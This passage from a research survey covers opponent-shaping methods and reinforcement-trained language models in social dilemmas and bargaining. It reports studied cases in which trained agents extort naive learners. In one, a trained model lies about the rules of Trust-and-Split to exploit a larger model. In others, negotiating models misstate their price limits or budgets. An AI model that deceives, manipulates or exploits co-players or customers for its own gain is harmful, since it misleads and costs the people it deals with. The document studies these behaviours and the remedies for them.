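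LOLA also worked in the Coin Game, where two players on a small grid collect red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If both players take every coin they can, they average 0 points. Naive learners ignored colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour.

LOLA needs the co-player's parameters, which a real competitor would hide. When Foerster and colleagues made each agent infer the other's policy from its moves, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%. LOLA also assumes that every co-player is a naive learner, even when it is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022), a paper that tries to correct this, describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped.

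This assumption can lead to heavy losses in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins one point, but if neither swerves, each loses 100. Lu and colleagues found that two LOLA agents averaged about −86 a round. Each kept going straight, which would have taught a naive learner to swerve.

### M-FOS: the co-player's whole course of learning

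Lu and colleagues designed their own method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping or M-FOS, to look much further ahead without knowing how the co-player learns. It treats the co-player's whole learning process as the environment:

1. Both players start with random policies and play an episode of the repeated game.
2. The co-player updates its policy by its own learning rule.
3. A network called the meta-policy reads both policies and chooses the agent's policy for the next episode.
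4. After 100 such episodes, an ordinary training algorithm adjusts the meta-policy to raise the agent's total score over all of them.
5. A new co-player starts from scratch, and the process repeats.

A sacrifice in the first episodes can therefore pay off if it makes the co-player more cooperative 50 episodes later.

Against a naive learner, M-FOS received an average reward of 1.49 and its co-player −0.14. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner became cooperative, then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The naive learner changes its policy in small steps, so it kept cooperating for a while after cooperation had stopped benefiting it.

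No fixed extortionate strategy can push a co-player that plays a best response below 0. To test M-FOS without the advantage of a slow co-player, Lu and colleagues trained it against one that could see its next policy and then play a best response. M-FOS still averaged 1.29. The two players' scores lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as in the zero-determinant extortion of Press and Dyson. The training algorithm was given no information about that strategy, which theorists had discovered ten years earlier.

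Foerster and colleagues had left open whether a more thorough search could find a way to exploit LOLA. Lu and colleagues found one by training M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, which mutates many networks and keeps the best. M-FOS then averaged 1.27 against LOLA's −0.09. With the other training method they tried, M-FOS settled on almost full cooperation with LOLA.

Two M-FOS agents that train together from the start face the same problem as two naive learners, because each meta-policy improves while treating the other as fixed. Lu and colleagues therefore first trained each agent against naive learners, then gradually replaced those learners with the other M-FOS agent. Afterward, the pair mostly played tit-for-tat and averaged 0.99 each.

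### Shaper: one network with a long memory

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, simplified M-FOS so that it could handle larger games. Their method, Shaper, replaces the two levels of policy with a single network that has a memory:

1. Shaper starts with an empty memory and a new naive learner as its co-player.
2. They play an episode, and Shaper chooses its actions from what it remembers.
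3. The naive learner updates its policy, while Shaper keeps its memory and leaves its parameters unchanged.
4. After many episodes, a search algorithm that tests small random changes adjusts Shaper's parameters to raise its total score.

The memory lets Shaper react to moves within an episode and also track how the co-player changes from one episode to the next.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ, so the players cannot gain by cooperating. A player can guarantee an average of 0 by choosing at random. Shaper averaged 0.9 against a naive learner's −0.9, winning about 95% of the rounds. A similar method without memory averaged 0. The naive learner lost because it kept adjusting to Shaper's past play, and Shaper could anticipate the adjustments.

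The table compares the methods in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers used different learning rates and game lengths, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Against a naive learner (agent, co-player) | Against its own kind |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 each |
| LOLA | 0.72, 0.46 | 0.96 each |
| M-FOS | 1.49, −0.14 | 0.99 each, after the gradual switch |
| Shaper | 1.9, −0.8 | not reported for this game |

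Shaper's result is close to the maximum of 2, which an agent gets by defecting against a co-player that always cooperates. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports a similar split between language models, where the shaper earned 3.96 points a round and its co-player earned 0.1.

High scores in larger games are harder to interpret. In the Coin Game, Shaper got 4.63 points an episode and the naive learner got −3.35. But Khan and colleagues noticed that an experienced agent can collect all the coins before a beginner reaches them, so the beginner never learns to play. The memoryless method did even better than Shaper. They concluded that the Coin Game is a poor test of shaping and recommended checking that the co-player can learn.

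In another grid world, both players gained. Players collect "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and when they meet, the mix each has collected determines how likely it is to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Two naive learners earned about 5.6 points each, but when Shaper played with a naive learner, Shaper earned 22.4 and the naive learner 21.5. Shaper quickly picked up most of the tokens, especially the "defect" ones, which left its co-player mainly "cooperate" tokens to collect. The co-player earned some reward with these and learned to prefer them, so it gained only because Shaper had limited its options.

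Another experiment comes close to directly testing whether an agent treats others as instruments. Khan and colleagues paired Shaper with a naive learner that stopped learning after two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma, a situation Shaper had not encountered in training. Once the learner stopped, Shaper could gain nothing more by shaping it. Shaper changed its behaviour and defected, whether the learner had stopped as a cooperator or as a defector. Defecting against the defector could be self-protection, but defecting against a cooperator that no longer learns can only be exploitation.

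### Why extortion can turn into cooperation

Agents that exploit learners this thoroughly do not look like promising partners for one another. Meulemans and colleagues explained why they can nevertheless learn to cooperate. They worked with agents that take a co-player's learning into account, which they call learning-aware, and identified three steps:

1. **Learning-aware agents extort naive learners.** This happens even if the learning-aware agent starts out always defecting, because it can observe that its co-player becomes more cooperative when cooperation pays.
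2. **Two extortioners push each other towards cooperation.** When Meulemans and colleagues took agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other, both became cooperative. An extortionate policy rewards its co-player for cooperating more, and here both players received that incentive.
3. **A mixed population keeps both pressures going.** Games against naive learners pull an agent away from mutual defection and towards extortion. Games against other learning-aware agents pull it from extortion towards cooperation.

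Groups that contained both naive learners and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, even when every policy started at unconditional defection, while groups of only learning-aware agents stayed at mutual defection. Without naive learners, an agent never observes a co-player changing its behaviour in response to incentives, so it gets no information about what shaping could achieve.

This account also explains why M-FOS needed a gradual switch and why LOLA works. A LOLA agent simulates its co-player taking naive learning steps, starting from the co-player's current policy. After a few steps, the simulated co-player still resembles a LOLA agent, so both pressures are present. After many steps, it has become a naive learner, and only the pressure to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed that LOLA pairs with a long look-ahead score badly. When they froze one of these policies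 and trained a new naive learner against it, the policy extorted the learner, so the bad scores came from two agents trying to extort each other.

To apply the idea to larger networks, they had to solve a problem of credit. A naive learner typically updates its policy from a batch of *B* games played in parallel. One action by the agent has only a small effect on that update, about 1/*B* of the total, but the update then changes the co-player's behaviour in all *B* games. Their method, COALA-PG, therefore gives an action in game *b* the credit

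$$\frac{1}{B}\big(\text{rest of this episode in game } b\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b'=1}^{B}\big(\text{all later episodes in game } b'\big)$$

and adds up the resulting updates over the batch. With 100 parallel games, an extra point now counts 0.01, while an extra point in every later game counts 1. The M-FOS rule gives too much weight to the present episode. With the same networks, agents that used it defected from the start, and so did groups of them.

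COALA-PG agents in a mixed group cooperated with each other and extorted the naive learners. They had to work out which type they were facing from the co-player's behaviour. A two-player version of Cleanup gave similar results. Two COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more fairly and attacked each other less than agents trained by the other methods. A naive learner paired with a COALA-PG agent did considerably more of the cleaning, but still earned more than naive learners paired with the other methods' agents.

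The mixed-group result needs independent confirmation. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, rebuilt COALA-PG from its description because there was no released code. Their version learned to shape naive learners as quickly as the original but did not reproduce the cooperation in mixed groups.

### Learning within a single game

The methods described so far need either special update rules or a strict division between fast naive learners and slower agents that observe them. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), whose team at Google overlaps with that of Meulemans and colleagues, removed both requirements in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They used sequence models, which are networks that produce the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Such a model can adapt to its co-player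 during a game while its parameters stay fixed, as a language model adapts to the text it is given.

Each game lasted 100 rounds. A learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, as in the LOLA experiments, but these were drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agents received no label identifying their co-player.

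Weis and colleagues trained some agents with a standard reinforcement learning method, advantage actor-critic, and others with a new method called Predictive Policy Improvement. In the new method, a sequence model learns to predict actions, observations and rewards. To choose an action, the agent uses the model to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimates the return $\hat{Q}$ of each option. It then shifts the probability *p* that the model gives to each action:

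$$\pi(a \mid x) \;\propto\; p(a \mid x)\, e^{\beta \hat{Q}(x,a)}$$

Here *x* is the game's history, and β was 0.01. If one action's estimated return is 10 points higher than the alternative's, its relative odds rise by only about 10%. But the model then trains on the games it has just played, so these shifts accumulate over 30 rounds of retraining.

With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues then removed one part of the setup at a time. Agents that trained only against other learners fell into mutual defection. So did agents that trained in the mixed pool but received their co-player's identity at the start of each game, as either the fixed strategy's probabilities or a marker for another learner.

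The second failure occurs, surprisingly, because the agents know whom they are playing. An agent that already knows a fixed strategy's probabilities can play well against it from the first move and never needs to adapt during the game. If neither learner adapts during the game, neither can gain by shaping the other.

To test this explanation, Weis and colleagues reproduced the steps separately. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to find a good response to each one within a single game. They then froze its parameters and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent still adapted within each game, but its way of adapting no longer changed. The new agent learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 points a round with the new training method and about 1.25 with the standard one. The 0.9 was less than the new agent would have earned from mutual cooperation,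 but more than the frozen agent earned.

Finally, they trained two such extortioners against each other. With the new method, both became more cooperative, at first over the course of each game and later in training from its start. With the standard method, the pairs also began to cooperate more, but some later went back to defecting. There were traces of the same sequence in the full mixed training, where the learners, partway through training, began a game by trying to extort each other and cooperated more as it went on.

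These agents cooperated even though every game had a known length. Weis and colleagues chose 100 rounds because their small networks behave over 100 rounds much as they would in an endless game. An agent that could count to 100 would have a reason to defect in the last round, and the experiments do not show whether such agents would still cooperate.

### Fixed extortioners and extortioners that still learn

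This is compatible with the earlier result that two extortioners with factor 3 never cooperate again after mutual defection, because that result holds for fixed strategies. If both players can still change their strategies, each has a reason to stop extorting.

In the game where cooperation gives the other player 3 points, the simplest extortioner with factor 3 cooperates with probability *a* = 0.6 after cooperation and *d* = 0 after defection. Each extra unit of cooperation therefore earns its co-player 0.8 points, even if the co-player is also an extortioner. So two extortioners can both raise their scores by forgiving a few defections, and even a naive learner would discover this.

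Suppose both players improve *a* and *d* by small naive steps. If each cooperates in a share *x* of rounds, it has the chance to use *a* in a share *x* of them and *d* in the rest, so the two probabilities grow in the ratio

$$\frac{\dot a}{\dot d} = \frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{d}{1-a}$$

The quantity (1 − *a*)² + *d*² therefore stays constant at 0.16. Starting from *a* = 0.6 and *d* = 0, both players end at *a* = 1 and *d* = 0.4. They always cooperate after cooperation and forgive 40% of defections, which is the generous strategy with factor 3. Each now earns 3 points a round instead of 1.

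Learning does not always lead to full cooperation. Responsiveness falls at first because forgiveness grows faster than the reward for cooperation. If the extortion factor is above about 4.2, responsiveness drops to one third before the two extortioners reach full cooperation, and neither then gains by cooperating more. With a factor of 5, they would stop improving when each cooperates about a third of the time. The agents in the experiments are more complex than those in this calculation, but it shows that learning can lead agents out of mutual extortion without any concern for the co-player.

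Lee and colleagues tested several shaping methods after their training had ended, in a tournament with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Those that had trained only against naive learners earned between 1.0 and 1.4 points a round against each other, close to the payoff for mutual defection. The outcome was better in the larger game with tokens, where two trained Shapers that met without further training earned about 16.5 points each, nearly three times as much as two naive learners.

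### Co-players that adapt but cannot push back

The agents in these experiments cooperate because they put pressure on each other. The rewards of the LOLA, M-FOS, Shaper and COALA-PG agents and of the sequence models do not include the co-player's points. Their behaviour also depends on how well the co-player can respond. COALA-PG agents cooperate with agents that can shape them and extort those that cannot. The sequence models mostly defected once they had identified a fixed strategy that did not reciprocate. Some of that defection was defensive, since many random strategies defect often, but an agent that gave substantial weight to its co-player's points would not have defected against some of the more cooperative strategies.

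Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, shows the same contrast in a single agent. DUOS is a network that learned how to update another network's policy. It uses only its own experience, without access to the co-player's policy or payoffs. Over 50 matches of 20 rounds, a naive learner came to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. DUOS averaged 3.96 points and the naive learner 0.90, less than the 1 point that mutual defection gives. When Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS's final policy fixed from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, which shows that its earlier cooperation had depended on how DUOS changed over time.

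Two copies of DUOS, by contrast, cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds. This is weaker evidence for mutual pressure than it seems, because Lee and colleagues rewarded each copy with the average of both scores when copies trained against each other. DUOS's behavior matched its rewards, since its partner's score counted towards its reward only when that partner was a copy.

A person who deals with a trained agent may be in a position similar to that of the frozen model. The person adapts during the interaction, and the agent can learn to take advantage of that. The frozen model had no way to make extortion less profitable for an agent that was still training. If a company has finished training its agent, a customer who holds out for better terms cannot change the agent's policy. If training continues on a thousand conversations at a time, one customer's refusal makes up about a thousandth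 of the update, but the customer bears the whole loss from refusing. COALA-PG avoids this difficulty because one agent plays all the parallel games and benefits in all of them, whereas a single customer plays only one.

Unlike naive learners, people can recognise manipulation, refuse an unfair split out of resentment, warn others or go elsewhere, and these abilities could protect them. Customers who refuse together, or an organisation that bargains for many of them, could also exert pressure that one person cannot. None of these experiments included people, and most of the co-players that lost out were simple algorithms that took small steps towards a higher score.

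The mixed training of Weis and colleagues suggests a more precise test: freeze one of two agents that have learned to cooperate with each other, and continue to train the other. If the cooperation depends on mutual pressure, the agent that is still learning should gradually return to extortion. If it keeps cooperating although extortion would earn it more, training has made its cooperation more stable, though the reason could as easily be habit as regard for the co-player.

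## Language models trained by reinforcement in dilemmas and bargaining

A language model starts with habits learned from human text, unlike the small networks in the shaping experiments. Since 2025, several groups have let such models play a game many times and reinforced whatever raised each model's own score. These experiments test whether considerate habits survive the training. Most also let the agents talk, so they can give reasons, make promises and lie.

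### Ten coins and a private hand

Piche and colleagues built three ten-round games for two language models. The first is the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. This game is probably in the models' training data, so the prompt leaves out its name and calls the actions A and B. In the second game, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without communicating. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player. Both sets of values are visible to both players, and they differ for at least one kind of item.

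The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the two never receive the same hand. The player whose hand beats the other's values each coin at 10 points, while the other player values each coin at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both state at the same moment how many coins they want. With claims $p_a$ and $p_b$, player *a* receives

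$$\frac{10\,p_a}{\max(10,\; p_a + p_b)}$$

coins. Both players see the hands and claims before the next round, so lies come to light.

The player with the better hand always does best to claim all ten coins, so only the other player faces a dilemma. If it also claims ten, it gets five coins, worth 5 points to it, and its co-player loses 50 points. A player that gave its co-player's points more than a tenth of the weight of its own would leave the coins to its co-player, even in a single round. Each player holds the better hand about half the time, so two players that always claim ten average 27.5 points each per round, while two that leave the coins to whoever values them more average 50.

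### Honest greed and profitable lies

Piche and colleagues first used ordinary self-play, rewarding each copy of a model only for its own points. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and every model became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them began with better results than mutual defection gives and gradually fell to that level. In the two division games, the Qwen models briefly got better results than greedy play gives, then became greedy. The Llama and Gemma models cooperated little in those games from the start, did badly, and went straight to greedy play.

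In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told each other truthfully which hand they held, and then both claimed all the coins. Their honesty probably lost them no coins. If a co-player claims everything regardless of the message it receives, a lie earns no extra coins, so training does not reinforce lying.

Lying became profitable once the number of coins the co-player claimed depended on what it read. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which they kept frozen and ran at low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one, and the gap in their scores kept widening. The smaller model sometimes misstated the rules. For example, when it held scissors against rock, it wrote that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS should claim fewer.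 GPT-OSS used its reasoning for arithmetic, did not check the claim, and accepted it. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, a learner also learned to exploit its co-player after about 150 steps.

The liar gains much less than the victim loses. An honest but greedy player with the worse hand gets five coins, worth 5 points to it. If the lie persuades the co-player to claim nothing, the liar gets ten coins, worth 10 points, while the co-player loses 50 points. An agent that cared even slightly about its co-player would not tell this lie.

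Both experiments rewarded the learner only for its own points. They differed mainly in whether its messages could change the co-player's actions. So an agent's honesty towards co-players that ignore its messages is weak evidence of how it will treat one that believes them. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) also found that agents' influence on other players depended on the reward. After training on games such as Avalon, in which some players have hidden roles, its agents were particularly good at inferring those roles and predicting other players' decisions. In separate tasks, they learned to steer others' votes when the reward explicitly included this.

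Piche and colleagues also trained models on the sum of both players' points. Pairs of these agents earned 49.9 points each in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. They had learned to act for the pair but not to protect themselves, and when they met greedy agents, they earned 17.5 points and the greedy agents 50.6. Playing greedily against a cooperator therefore earned an agent 0.7 points more than cooperating would have, and its co-player lost 32.4. A cooperator that claimed everything whenever it had the better hand would still have averaged 25, so these agents must sometimes have claimed less even then.

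### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method that three of them had developed with other researchers for small networks, to get cooperation that greedy agents cannot exploit. LOLA would be impractical for language models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters.

Ordinary training credits an action with the agent's own advantage, $A^1$, which is how much more the agent earned from that round on than in comparable games. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, so the credit for an action in round *t* becomes

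$$C_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,A^2_t \sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k$$

In the added term, $A^2_t$ is the co-player's advantage, which is positive if the round went better than usual for them. The sum covers the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with more weight on recent ones, and is positive if the game has been going well for the agent. The coefficient β scales the whole term, and at β = 0 only ordinary training remains.

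Suppose β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, as in the paper's prisoner's dilemma, and an action has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its co-player. If the agent's advantage in the only earlier round was 2, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × 1.8 = 2.43. The credit is then 1.43, and the generous action becomes more likely. If the agent's earlier advantage was −2, the credit is −3.43 and the action becomes less likely, so the update directly trains the agent to reciprocate.

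The method assumes that a co-player chooses an action more often the more it expects to gain from it. If the agent treats its co-player well after rounds that went well for the agent, and badly after rounds that went badly, the co-player has a reason to produce more good rounds. Training counts the co-player's rewards as a benefit when the agent has done well and as a harm when it has done badly. An agent with real regard for its co-player would count them as a benefit in both cases. Training requires access to the co-player's rewards, but the finished model does not.

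The table gives the average points per round in Trust-and-Split, with the row agent's score first.

| | Against a greedy agent | Against a summed-reward agent | Against an Advantage Alignment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Greedy** | 27.5, 27.5 | 50.6, 17.5 | 30.0, 26.2 |
| **Summed reward** | 17.5, 50.6 | 49.9, 49.9 | 37.1, 44.9 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 26.2, 30.0 | 44.9, 37.1 | 41.6, 41.6 |

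Advantage Alignment agents lose little to greedy agents, and greedy agents do worse against them than Advantage Alignment agents do against each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, they start by cooperating, so they lose one round to an agent that always defects, then defect too. In one Trust-and-Split game, an agent punished a co-player for a greedy claim and resumed sharing once the co-player did.

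They also seem to exploit unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1, but these averages include two failed training runs, out of eight, in which the agent turned greedy despite the new term. If those two agents treated cooperators as other greedy agents did, the other six earned about 43 points and left their co-players about 44, so the failed runs could explain the whole gap. They could not explain all of it in Split No-Comm, where the reported scores are 134 to 102.7 and the same correction gives about 131 to 114. Full cooperation there would give each player about 128. The successful agents thus took some advantage of a co-player that never retaliated, as one would expect if they cooperated mainly because it earned them more points.

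To test whether an opponent could learn to beat these agents, Piche and colleagues froze them and trained new learners against them with ordinary reinforcement learning. The learners found no way to exploit them and ended up cooperating. By contrast, the frozen sequence models in Weis and colleagues' experiments were extorted because they had learned to find the best reply to whatever opponent they faced. A frozen agent can therefore resist exploitation if its policy already includes punishment.

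Without the added term (β = 0), every run became greedy, even though the agents still played half their games against earlier versions of themselves. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the two division games. The failed runs may have had a partly technical cause, because their text gradually drifted and broke the required format. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo3, a model from another family, all three runs broke down into malformed output, so the method needs further work before it transfers to other models.

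### One shaper, two games

Advantage Alignment uses influence over a co-player to reach cooperation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* used a related method, ShapeLLM, to study how far such influence can move a co-player toward cooperation or away from it. ShapeLLM adapts M-FOS and Shaper to language models by putting the shaper's memory into its prompt as a tally of how often each outcome has occurred. The naive learner updates after each episode of 20 rounds, while the shaper updates only after five episodes.

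With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, two naive learners ended up defecting against each other and earning 1 point each. A shaper earned 3.96 points a round and left the naive learner with 0.10. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while and then slowly withdrew most of the rest. Against learners that started less cooperative, it kept cooperating for longer and still earned at least 3.95. A naive learner gained no advantage from a tally of the current episode alone, so the shaper's result depended on observing how its co-player changed between episodes.

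The same method produced a very different result in the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each choose stag or hare. If both choose stag, each gets 4 points, and if both choose hare, each gets 1. If they choose differently, the one who chose stag gets nothing and the other gets 3. Both do best by choosing stag together, but a hunter who chooses stag risks getting nothing. Two naive learners settled on hare in nine out of ten runs. With a shaper, every run settled on stag, and each player earned about 3.96 points.

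The shaper earned the same amount in both games, while its co-player got almost nothing in one and almost the maximum in the other. The shaper was rewarded only for its own points. In the stag hunt it could get 4 points only if its co-player also got 4, so it led the co-player to a good outcome without having to value that outcome.

In a third game, a prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation was 6 instead of 3, and the co-player's payoffs were unchanged. The shaper then led a naive learner to cooperate, and the learner earned 2.86. The paper also considered rewarding the shaper with both players' points. Cooperating would then earn the shaper 6 instead of 4 if the co-player cooperated, and 4 instead of 2 if the co-player defected. Since the shaper would cooperate either way, the co-player could safely defect and exploit it, as happened to the summed-reward agents in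 Trust-and-Split.

These agents used a model with only 2 billion parameters and chose each move with a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces, so they could not promise, threaten or lie in words. The experiments show that a language model can learn to steer a co-player through moves alone, but they did not test what it could do in conversation. The co-players it exploited were again naive learners.

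### Buyers and sellers with private prices

Bargaining over a price gives both sides a motive to mislead, because each knows something the other would like to know. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) set up sales of cheap goods such as rice, salt and soap. The seller has a lowest acceptable price and the buyer a highest one. The buyer's limit is always above the seller's, so a deal that benefits both is always possible. In each round, both simultaneously send a message and an offer. If the buyer offers at least what the seller asks, they trade at the midpoint of the two offers. The difference between the two limits is the surplus, which the price divides between buyer and seller.

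A language model with access to both limits read each conversation and rated the honesty of the agents on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Score | Conduct |
|---|---|
| 0 | Lies outright about its own limit |
| 1 | Misleads without technically lying |
| 2 | Holds back unhelpful facts but does not mislead |
| 3 | Is quite open but still bargains for itself |
| 4 | Helps the other side even against its own interest |

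Honesty was already low before any training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. When only one side knew both sides' price limits, that side's honesty score averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. In a game where neither side knew the other's limit, Claude Opus 4.7, selling a loaf of bread, said it could not go below $2.30, although its limit was $1.32. Human text contains plenty of haggling, so a model trained on it may well have learned both to share and to bluff.

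The untrained models gained little from misleading each other. Almost all of them reached a deal. Contrary to what game theory predicts, the side that knew both limits usually got the smaller share, because it conceded towards a high or low opening offer from the side that knew less. Models with different honesty scores also earned nearly the same amounts when playing copies of themselves.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to maximise its own share of the surplus. They used two training methods and at first trained only one side, against a frozen copy of the original model. Under the training conditions, the trained buyers moved the price in their favour by about 45% of the surplus, and their honesty fell by about 0.35 points. The trained sellers moved the price in their favour by 35% of the surplus with one method and 47% with the other,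 and their honesty fell by 0.44 and 0.72 points respectively.

With the second method, the average price ended slightly above the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have done better to walk away. This is exploitation even by a stricter standard than the loss of cooperative gains, but it depended on a weakness in the frozen buyer, which accepted deals that were unprofitable under its own instructions. The two trained sellers also reached deals 13 and 28 percentage points less often. Every deal in these games creates value, so the missed deals reduced the joint gain.

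Training one model to play both roles against itself did not restore fairness. Prices moved in the seller's favour in most conditions, and the two sides reached fewer deals. In one condition, where only the buyer knew both limits, the seller's share rose by 0.15 of the surplus while the buyer's fell by 0.22, so their joint gain fell from 0.90 to 0.83. As in Trust-and-Split, training each side on its own results made the pair worse off.

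The drop in honesty is harder to interpret than the change in price. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the trained model's language stayed bland while its offers became more extreme. Before joint training, the seller in a salt sale wrote that it wanted a fair price and asked for $5.50. After training, it wrote nearly the same but asked for $7.00, more than the buyer's limit of $6.17. The judge scored the seller's honesty 2 in the first conversation and 0 in the second. The judge also saw the offers, so part of this drop may reflect harder bargaining rather than a change in wording. The false claim that scissors beat rock is clearer evidence of learned deception, because anyone can check it against the rules.

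The design also gave sellers little incentive to be honest. The agents remembered nothing from one sale to the next, so a seller could not lose customers by misleading them or win any by being fair. A model that dealt with the same buyers again might learn to be more honest, although it could do so to secure later sales. Training also used a single model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

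### Bargaining with larger models

Experiments with pairs of small models can establish causes, because researchers can compare the same model before and after training in a game with known payoffs. They show that a model's earlier training does not reliably prevent it from becoming greedy. They cannot show how often this would happen in products, which companies train on many tasks with many rewards. A model that has learned to claim every coin may do so only in that game and cooperate as much as before elsewhere.

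Reciprocity is also easier with only two players, because a punishment hits only the player that was greedy. The players don't compete for the favour of an audience, such as customers or voters. A larger learner might find better lies, though a larger co-player might detect more of them.

Results with larger models suggest that training for one's own gain still works at that size. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen buyer with 30 billion parameters against a fixed seller. The reward was the buyer's share of the surplus, with a penalty for offers above its budget. The buyer's strategy went through four phases:

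1. It stopped opening near its budget and learned to make very low first offers.
2. The offers became so low that sellers often refused, and many negotiations ended without a deal.
3. It raised its opening offers a little and reached deals again.
4. It lowered them once more, but now kept the seller talking for longer and still reached a deal about 90% of the time.

The trained buyer earned an average of 77% of the available surplus on products it had not seen in training, counting failed negotiations as zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 earned 40%, and the untrained Qwen model earned about 1%. In one sale, the trained buyer with a $56 budget opened at $10 and later offered $30, saying "I can go no higher". Liu and colleagues call this persuasion. It also fits the definition of deception based on effects, because the statement was false, the model's instructions included its true budget, and the seller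 agreed to $30. Human buyers also make such claims, and many sellers give them little weight.

The trained seller of salt and soap had made buyers lose money. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the trained buyer could not do this to the seller because the software blocked any sale below the seller's cost, though the buyer could still take most of the surplus. An external limit like this is simple and does not depend on either agent's motives, but it guarantees only that the protected agent is no worse off than it would be without a deal.

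In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) looked more closely at where a trained agent's gains come from. They trained Gemma 4 models of four sizes to act as sellers, negotiating contracts with seven to ten terms. On some terms, such as price, one side's gain is the other's loss. Other terms matter more to one side than to the other, so both can gain if each gives way on the terms it cares less about. The sellers trained on their own results against buyers whose weights were fixed, and then negotiated with two other models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

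The table compares outcomes for the two larger sellers before and after training. Scores run from 0 for a party's worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and the comparison covers negotiations in which both the trained and untrained versions of the model reached a deal.

| Seller and training | Seller's change | Buyer's change | Joint change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters, lower learning rate | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
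| 12 billion parameters, higher learning rate | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion parameters, lower learning rate | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 31 billion parameters, higher learning rate | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

The buyer's loss was about nine tenths of the seller's gain at the lower learning rate and about half at the higher rate, where the joint result improved. The 31-billion seller earned almost the same in both cases, so a designer who looked only at its score would have no reason to prefer the version in which the buyer lost less. Neither version's reward gave any weight to the buyer. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once and for different numbers of steps, so the learning rate may not explain the difference. The result does show that sellers with similar earnings can affect their co-players very differently.

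Reinforcement can make language models more accommodating in bargaining. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained two Qwen models to imitate example negotiations. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement against a fixed co-player then restored the number of deals but lost part of the gain in surplus. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to their reward, which did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a foolish acceptance. The models became more accommodating because the reward favoured closing deals, not because they had learned to care about the other side.

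### Changing the terms of the game

Advantage Alignment and the mixed training of Weis and colleagues try to produce cooperation by changing how agents learn. *CoopEval* (2026) instead compared ways of changing the game, using recent language models that had no special training for such games. The models consistently defected in one-round dilemmas, so a model may need no further training to act selfishly in them. Cooperation recovered most when players could make contracts or hand over their decisions to a third-party mediator.

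A contract works by changing the payoffs. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a binding fine of more than 1 point for defecting makes cooperation the best response. The fine works equally well on an agent that gives no weight to its co-player's payoff, if someone can detect the defection and collect the fine. In Trust-and-Split, where the lower-hand player gains 5 points by claiming everything, a fine of 6 would be enough. A contract covering a negotiation in ordinary language is harder to write, because someone must first decide which statements count as lies and which offers count as greedy.

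## Language models selected for winning over an audience

The job of deciding which statements are lies often falls to an audience with no means of doing it. Sellers compete for customers, candidates for voters, and chat assistants for users who press a thumbs-up button. In two-party bargaining, an agent gains by misleading the party it deals with, but here it gains by winning the choice of a third party, who usually sees what each agent claims and not whether it is true. (Software that sets prices also competes for customers, but a buyer can at least read the price.)

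### Why unchecked claims pay

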